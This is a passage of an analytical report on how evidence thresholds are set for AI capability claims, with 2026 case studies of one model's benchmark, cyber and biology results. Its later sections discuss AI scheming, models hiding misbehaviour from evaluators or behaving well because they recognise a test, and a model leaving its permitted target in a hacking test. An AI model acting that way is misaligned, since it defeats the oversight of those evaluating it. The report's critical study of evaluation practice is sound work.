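Safety teams would get less from a fixed standard, because they often have to act on possibilities that are too uncertain to assert. Under a 95% standard, if evaluators say nothing about a dangerous skill, its probability could be anywhere from zero to 95%, and the hypothetical safety team wants safeguards at 1%. The same standard could also allow misleading negative claims. After thirty independent failures, there was still a 2.3% probability that the model could exploit defended software. The company could announce that the model can't do this, which would mislead a reader who needed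 to be 99% sure. To protect every reader, a fixed standard would have to be as strict as the strictest reader requires.

Evaluators could raise the standard to 99% for calling a claim either "established" or "ruled out", and call everything in between "not settled". This would be honest and hard to abuse. But a large share of the interesting claims about AI capabilities would probably be "not settled", which doesn't help anyone who has to decide now.

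The alternative is to write a separate summary for each audience from the same record. Jeffrey allowed for this too, since his scientist may give one verdict for the child and another for the monkey. Evaluation Cards already show the same data differently to researchers and to policy staff, though without giving verdicts. For the invented test, the summary for customers might read, "We have not shown that the model can exploit new flaws. We advertise a skill only when we are at least 80% sure of it." The one for regulators might read, "We treat the model as able to exploit new flaws, because we add safeguards whenever the probability is above 1%."

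Audiences overlap, so a journalist may read both summaries and ask which one the company believes. Stating the threshold in each summary largely answers that question. It also lets readers with different priorities see that the verdict may not suit them, since the hospital might reasonably want 95% where the company accepted 80%. A fixed high standard still seems right for a press release headline, which reaches everyone and is too short to state a threshold. Tailored summaries are better when the writer knows who will read them and what those readers have to decide.

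People who can't choose a threshold can often choose someone to do it for them, as patients rely on doctors and shoppers rely on consumer magazines. The hospital could ask its insurer, which would also lose money if the software failed. The hospital then wouldn't need a simpler record from the developer, as long as the insurer could read the full one. Each user can therefore apply a threshold, if only through someone with roughly the same interests. Members of the public who might be harmed by an attack have no contract with anyone, and they depend on a regulator or government institute to apply a threshold for them.

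### The separation that survives

Evaluators can keep the record separate from the final verdict, but not from every value judgement. OpenAI's glossary defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. A common record can hold the evaluations and leave the assessments to its users. But every evaluation includes small assessments, such as deciding that twelve harnesses were enough or that a run with a leftover file was cheating.

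The record should show these decisions. Rudner similarly ended his paper by proposing that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made instead. In the invented case, one sentence would be enough: "We stopped after twelve harnesses because another would have cost $50,000." Readers with more to lose could then see that the testers had set the limit according to their own budget.

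A laboratory has achieved this much if a reader can change the threshold and reach a different verdict without asking the laboratory to run or relabel anything. The 18 successes pass this test because users with thresholds of 1% and 80% can reach different verdicts from the same log. The thirty failures on defended programs pass only for users who don't need much certainty. A user with a strict threshold could tell from the record that ten programs were too few, but would then have to find someone to test more.

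## How to tell a justified difference in standards from a double standard

A company may have a good reason to accept weak evidence for one claim and demand strong evidence for another. The claims may differ in meaning, or an error about one may do more harm than an error about the other. The difference in thresholds is justified if either reason explains it, but it is a double standard if the company's own interest explains it instead.

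If there is a 36% probability that the invented company's model can exploit new flaws, the company can add safeguards and decline to advertise the skill without being inconsistent. Suppose it instead advertises the skill and tells a regulator that the evidence is too weak to justify safeguards. By the formula F/(F + M), advertising at 36% makes sense only if the company considers a lost sale at least 1.8 times as bad as a customer buying a tool that doesn't work. Going without safeguards makes sense only if it considers an unnecessary safeguard more than half as bad as an attack that the safeguard would have stopped. If the company wouldn't put both ratios in writing, it probably has a double standard.

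It is hard to say more than that a difference is probably a double standard, because the definition depends on motive, and launch pages and safety reports rarely contain evidence of it. An outsider can often show that the consequences of error don't explain a difference, but haste, habit or honest disagreement still might.

### Four tests

The four tests below are this report's proposals and do not come from a published standard, although STREAM already calls for developers to report whether they chose their score ranges before testing.

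| Test | Where an outsider could look | Innocent reason for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker fix the threshold before seeing the result? | Dated policies and preregistrations | The test was new, and nobody knew what a worrying score would be |
| Does the threshold follow from error costs that the speaker has named? | Any published estimate of the harm from a miss and from a false alarm | The costs are hard to estimate |
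| Would the speaker keep the threshold if the result had gone the other way? | The speaker's treatment of earlier results it disliked | The earlier cases differed in some relevant way |
| Does the speaker affirm a proposition to one audience and deny it to another? | Launch pages, safety reports and testimony, side by side | The statements concern different versions, set-ups or tasks |

A good answer to one question isn't enough, since a company can set a self-serving threshold years in advance. Telling different audiences contradictory things is the most damaging failure, but it is easy to accuse a company of this wrongly. For example, "the model can write exploits" and "the product will not write exploits" are both true when a capable model is behind a good filter.

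### Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% in the standard harness.

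OpenAI had explained the difference between the harnesses five weeks earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, and drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. The model keeps only a record of recent moves and its own short notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when its researchers retained the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output.

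Whether Astra "saturates" the benchmark depends on the harness. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's memory features, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so a better model would score about the same. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its choice of harness. Its customers use the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a customer who wants to know what Astra can do should look at the higher score. OpenAI also argued for these settings before it published any result for Astra, though outsiders can't tell whether it had already tried an early Astra on the public games. OpenAI had even published an unflattering result from its preferred harness, Sol's 38.3%, which was below the 48% it estimated for the average human tester.

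The comparison with other models is harder to defend. The launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with standard-harness scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In July OpenAI had advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests with the two settings switched on, and by that reasoning 7.8% understates Sol. If the settings raised Sol's score on the private games by the same factor as on the public ones, it would have scored about 22%. Astra would still be far ahead in a fair comparison, whether that is 99.9% against about 22% with the settings on or 62.7% against 7.8% on the standard harness.

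A footnote to the table says that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but it omits the 62.7% and doesn't state that the other models ran in a different harness, so many readers missed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated the mixed comparison without a caveat. A reconciliation like the one Regulation G requires for adjusted profits would have prevented this, and ARC Prize now plans to list both scores for each model.

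So OpenAI departed from its own rule in one row of the table, where following it would have made the new model's lead look smaller. That fits a double standard, but it doesn't establish the motive. The 7.8% was Sol's official score, and Sol may not have had an official score in the other harness when OpenAI compiled the table.

### The scores that changed after the launch

The best evidence about motive comes from archived copies of the announcement. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several scores changed within hours of the first version. Astra's rate of hallucination, or confidently stated falsehood, fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, both of which helped Astra.

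But OpenAI later reversed these changes. The hallucination rate went back to 4.2%, and Fable's score, which had risen to 83% when Forlini wrote, is back to the original 87.8% in the announcement. Other early changes helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. The announcement also includes tests that Astra lost. A company that cared only about looking good would have left out the result on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

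A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version gives 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at a lower setting. According to a note on the announcement, scores are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI probably replaced one setting's score with the best of six. The change is harmless here because OpenAI states the rule and the scores are close together.

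The hallucination rate is more troubling because readers can't judge how meaningful the change was. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the safety report doesn't even give the number of test items. A fall from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance if the test had 100 questions, but not if it had 5,000. Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to maximise the score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model, harness and grading often keep changing until the last few days before a launch. The archived copies are consistent with both explanations. Chen would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score, which would help readers tell benchmaxxing from routine late changes.

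### Sceptics who discount only the successes

People who doubt AI systems can have double standards as well. A critic would have one if they said in July that Sol's 7.8% proved that language models can't learn new games, then said in September that Astra's 99.9% proved only that OpenAI had built a good harness. The harness can also explain a failure. In one of the public games, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could remember its own reasoning.

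The Next Web's headline comes close to this mistake by crediting the harness, not the model, with the 99.9%. The standard harness is a harness too, so the 62.7% "came from a harness" in the same sense. OpenAI's settings can't explain the result alone either, since Sol had them in July and scored 38.3% on the public games. The article itself is more careful, calling the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous and pointing out that the two settings are documented features any developer can use.

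Readers can still reasonably demand more evidence for a success if it could be false in a specific way, such as through leaked answers, or if the claim is much broader than the test. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system meets this definition. Its reason is that the games, unlike most of the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals, which is true no matter who made the model.

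ARC Prize also reports that it wrongly predicted AI systems would need far more exploratory actions than people, even in games they solved. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Publishing this evidence against its own forecast is some sign that ARC Prize would keep its standards when a result goes the other way. It has also committed itself to the condition that a general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, because a critic who names no such condition can reject every success in turn.

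### Astra's Critical cyber rating

OpenAI made four statements about Astra's hacking ability in four weeks, each aimed at a somewhat different audience:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggests that Astra "may meet" the threshold | Described its work on monitoring and containment |
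| 1 September | It now believes that Astra meets the threshold | Announced a release with limits on advanced cyber work |
| 3 September | Astra is "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity, among other fields | Began the release |

The first statement, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), commits the company to very little, because "cannot rule out" fairly describes any probability above a low threshold, whether 2% or 60%. In the second, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. By the third, *Path to Astra* (2026), it was asserting the capability. One would expect this sequence from a company that acts on a low probability and waits for a higher one before it makes a claim.

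The statements are also about different things. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. "State-of-the-art" means only that a model does better than its competitors. A model could lead every benchmark and still fall short of Critical, and two competing models could both be Critical though only one leads. OpenAI never told customers that Astra was strong while telling safety audiences that it was weak, so it didn't contradict itself.

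OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already defined the Critical capability threshold in almost the same words in April 2025, sixteen months before the first statement about Astra. But the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The expert evidence OpenAI describes concerns browsers and operating systems, and a stricter reader might want more kinds of target. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the word cautiously, which is sensible when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

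#### The perfect score on ExploitBench

The evidence behind the marketing claim was weaker in one respect than the evidence behind the safety rating. The announcement's opening paragraph says Astra saturates ExploitBench with 100%. In this benchmark, a model must build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be "artificially inflated" because Astra may have met old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then achieved the same result with a different flaw it recalled from memory.

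The scoring is also generous, because each flaw counts in full if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts at each flaw would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. Astra probably does better than that, because it scored 100% even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, but a score of 100% doesn't mean it never fails.

OpenAI's safety staff therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Their decision to build it shows that the staff who assigned the rating wanted better evidence than the figure in the opening paragraph. Astra scored 39.0% on the second test. The drop from 100% doesn't measure contamination, because the second test appears to give credit only for a complete attack, and some of its flaws may not allow one.

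The consequences of error suggest the opposite arrangement, because a possibly inflated score can justify a precaution but is a poor basis for an advertisement. OpenAI can fairly answer that the same announcement mentions the contamination concern further down and gives the result of the newer test, and that Astra beat Sol on both tests. The claim to lead the field probably holds, and only the perfect score needed a caveat beside it.

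Customers could also misread what OpenAI was selling, because it measured these scores with its production safeguards off, and the released version refuses to write even a demonstration of an exploit. The announcement states this several screens below its use of "state-of-the-art".

#### Two readings of the Critical rating

OpenAI may have called Astra dangerous to make it sound powerful, but the effects of the rating make pure publicity a less likely motive. The rating hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and restricting some of what customers could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave Axios the news first, so OpenAI evidently wanted attention, but a company that wanted to warn the public would want attention too.

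Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a cyber model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced the Critical finding and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post on 1 September, so the finding never triggered a halt. The company may have held back the word "meets" until it was ready, or its experts may have needed those 25 days to build the attacks on browsers and operating systems that settled the question. OpenAI had already paused some of the work before it reached a finding, which fits the second explanation better, but the public documents don't show when its staff first thought that Astra had crossed the threshold.

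### Effort in danger tests and launch tests

In 2024, critics complained that AI companies tried less hard to draw out a model's abilities when testing for danger than researchers routinely did to get a good benchmark score. Anthropic conceded that year that some of its danger tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, but it believed the effect was small. Some critics inferred that a developer that skipped such steps didn't want to find the full capability. But a weaker effort can be defensible when a model is far below the danger level, provided the developer leaves a large enough safety margin.

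OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for strong elicitation in danger tests, and Astra's cyber tests largely met this standard. OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit from ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, to see the model's full ability. Many cyber scores in the launch table are the same scores reported for the danger tests, so a single record of those tests serves both marketing and safety claims.

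The best-documented exception in 2026 concerns the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch table gives it 5.5% on the test with 20 recent flaws. According to a footnote, that score is an artefact of a 300-turn limit that customers using the model at full effort wouldn't face, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. So a danger test held the model to a tighter limit than its customers faced, which roughly halved its score. The lower figure makes Astra look seven times as good as Sol instead of about three and a half times, and makes Sol, which was already on sale, look less dangerous.

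This looks self-serving, but OpenAI itself had raised the figure to 11.5% for a while on launch day. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The footnote, by contrast, says that 5.5% is too low because of the turn limit. Both explanations may be true, but they support different scores as the fair one. A record of both scores, with their reasoning levels and turn limits, would have let customers and safety teams each choose the right score for their purpose.

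#### Biology tests with new thresholds

For biology, OpenAI needed to know whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and it introduced three new tests along with an older one. All four use unpublished laboratory data or data kept back from the model. On three of them it ran both the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse:

| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only version | Preliminary threshold |
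|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Refusals did not keep Astra below these thresholds, since removing them made little difference and lowered one score. The results are weaker evidence of what a better harness or further training would do. On the older test, in which the model predicts whether altered viral shells will assemble, Astra came much closer to the threshold, scoring 0.528 against 0.600.

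The framework defines such thresholds as levels that OpenAI has set in advance. OpenAI based the three in the table partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. It published them in the same document as Astra's scores, so outsiders can't confirm which came first. This is a weak answer to the question about timing, but an honest team would have to do the same the first time it used a new test. The next model will allow a more useful check, because OpenAI will have to keep the thresholds or explain publicly why it moved them.

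Another way to look for unequal effort is to see how evaluators react to a surprisingly low score. When Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI was "puzzled", read the logs and traced the result to two settings. Astra scored 0.0% on an older biology test, on which Sol had scored 7.6%. The test showed the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. If naming the right protein was enough to pass, picking one at random would have scored 20%, so a zero suggests a problem with the format or instructions at least as much as a lack of skill.

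OpenAI examined the logs of this test and has retired it. But the main fault it describes is that some earlier versions of Astra learned from a file setting that there was only one right answer. That would have helped the model, so it can't explain the score of zero. OpenAI may have decided, sensibly, that a test it was retiring wasn't worth repairing. But a low score on a danger test is convenient for a developer, and evaluators should look for errors in it as hard as they would in a result that spoiled a launch.

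### The dispute over evidence of scheming

The cases so far concern companies, but safety researchers may also accept weak evidence for conclusions they find important. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this charge against research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They work at the AI Security Institute, so the criticism comes from within safety research. They compare scheming research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which they say researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

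In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan or named two things in front of her. More anecdotes like this wouldn't settle the matter, because each would have the same two explanations. Similarly, when a language model plots against its user in a transcript, it may have a hidden goal or be continuing a story that the prompt set up.

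Researchers who study scheming could reply that safety decisions need less certainty. If a missed schemer would be disastrous and an extra monitor takes few resources, a 1% probability may justify the monitor. This is a good argument for the monitor, but a low threshold for action doesn't make an ambiguous transcript stronger evidence. Suppose 90% of scheming models would produce such a transcript, and 60% of models without hidden goals would too because the prompt leads them to. The transcript then multiplies the odds of scheming by 1.5, which raises a probability of 1% to about 1.5%, so anyone who adds the monitor is relying almost entirely on what they believed before reading it.

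Another reply is that researchers often want to show only that a behaviour is possible. One carefully checked transcript can show that a model will deceive someone in a contrived situation, but not how often models do this in ordinary use or that a lasting goal lies behind it. The criticism is easy to answer if a paper makes only the first claim, but it applies in full if the paper's title or press release implies either of the others.

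The question about opposite results is especially useful for claims about scheming. Navaie warns that a model may hide its misbehaviour from evaluators, so that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". The warning is fair, but a clean result and a bad result on the same test can't both be evidence of scheming, and a researcher who becomes more worried after either one isn't learning from the test. Suppose that 10% of models scheme, and that a test catches bad behaviour in 60% of schemers and 20% of the rest. A bad result then raises the probability of scheming to 25%, and a clean result lowers it to about 5%. If the test is poor at catching schemers, a clean result lowers the probability by very little.

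Reassuring results should be held to the same standard of evidence as alarming ones. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the systems around a hacking test instead of solving the task. The launch announcement reports that Sol went outside its permitted target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, and it calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Someone who doubts that the 48% shows a hidden motive in Sol should also doubt that the 0% shows good values in Astra, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the safety report saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI was right to add this caveat, but it should have included it with the announcement's headline claim as well.

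The criticisms of method can be right or wrong whoever makes them. Researchers who study scheming get more attention when they find it, and a government institute might have its own reasons to prefer calm or alarm, but explaining the dispute by these interests would be guessing at motives without evidence.

### Whether error costs can excuse any threshold

All of this depends heavily on the consequences of error, and a determined speaker can describe those consequences in whatever way justifies the standard they want. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That indicates the size of the worst outcome, but the framework doesn't state how likely a capable model is to cause it, or what the consequences of a false alarm would be.

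Suppose the damage would be $200 billion and unnecessary safeguards would cost $20 million. If a capable model without safeguards had a 1 in 100 chance of causing the damage, a miss would cost $2 billion on average, and the threshold would be about 1%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, a miss would cost $2 million on average, and the threshold would be about 91%. A company could plausibly defend either threshold, even though both calculations use the same published estimate of the harm.

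Publishing all the figures before a test would make this harder. A company that had committed to 1 in 100 could not switch to 1 in 100,000 after its new model got an awkward score without anyone noticing. Critics could dispute the estimate before anyone knew whom it favoured. The company would also have to use the same figures elsewhere. If it told a regulator that a month's delay would cost $500 million but put the cost at $20 million in its safety policy, someone would eventually compare the two.

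But advance publication can't stop a company from choosing convenient figures or writing a policy that leaves it wide discretion. OpenAI's framework leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework is clearly better than the previous version but doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and argues that reducing the risks effectively will take more than industry self-regulation.

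No test of this kind can be complete, as one clause shows. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. The clause was public long before Astra, and the consequences of error partly justify it, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

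But that is also when a competitor is taking OpenAI's customers and the company most wants to relax its standard. It would make the same decision whether it was weighing the consequences or serving its own interest, and an outsider who saw only the decision couldn't tell which. The tests work best when the two conflict, as when a company delays a profitable release or publishes a score that embarrasses it. When they don't, the only real protection is to have someone who doesn't gain from the release estimate the consequences before anyone has run the test.
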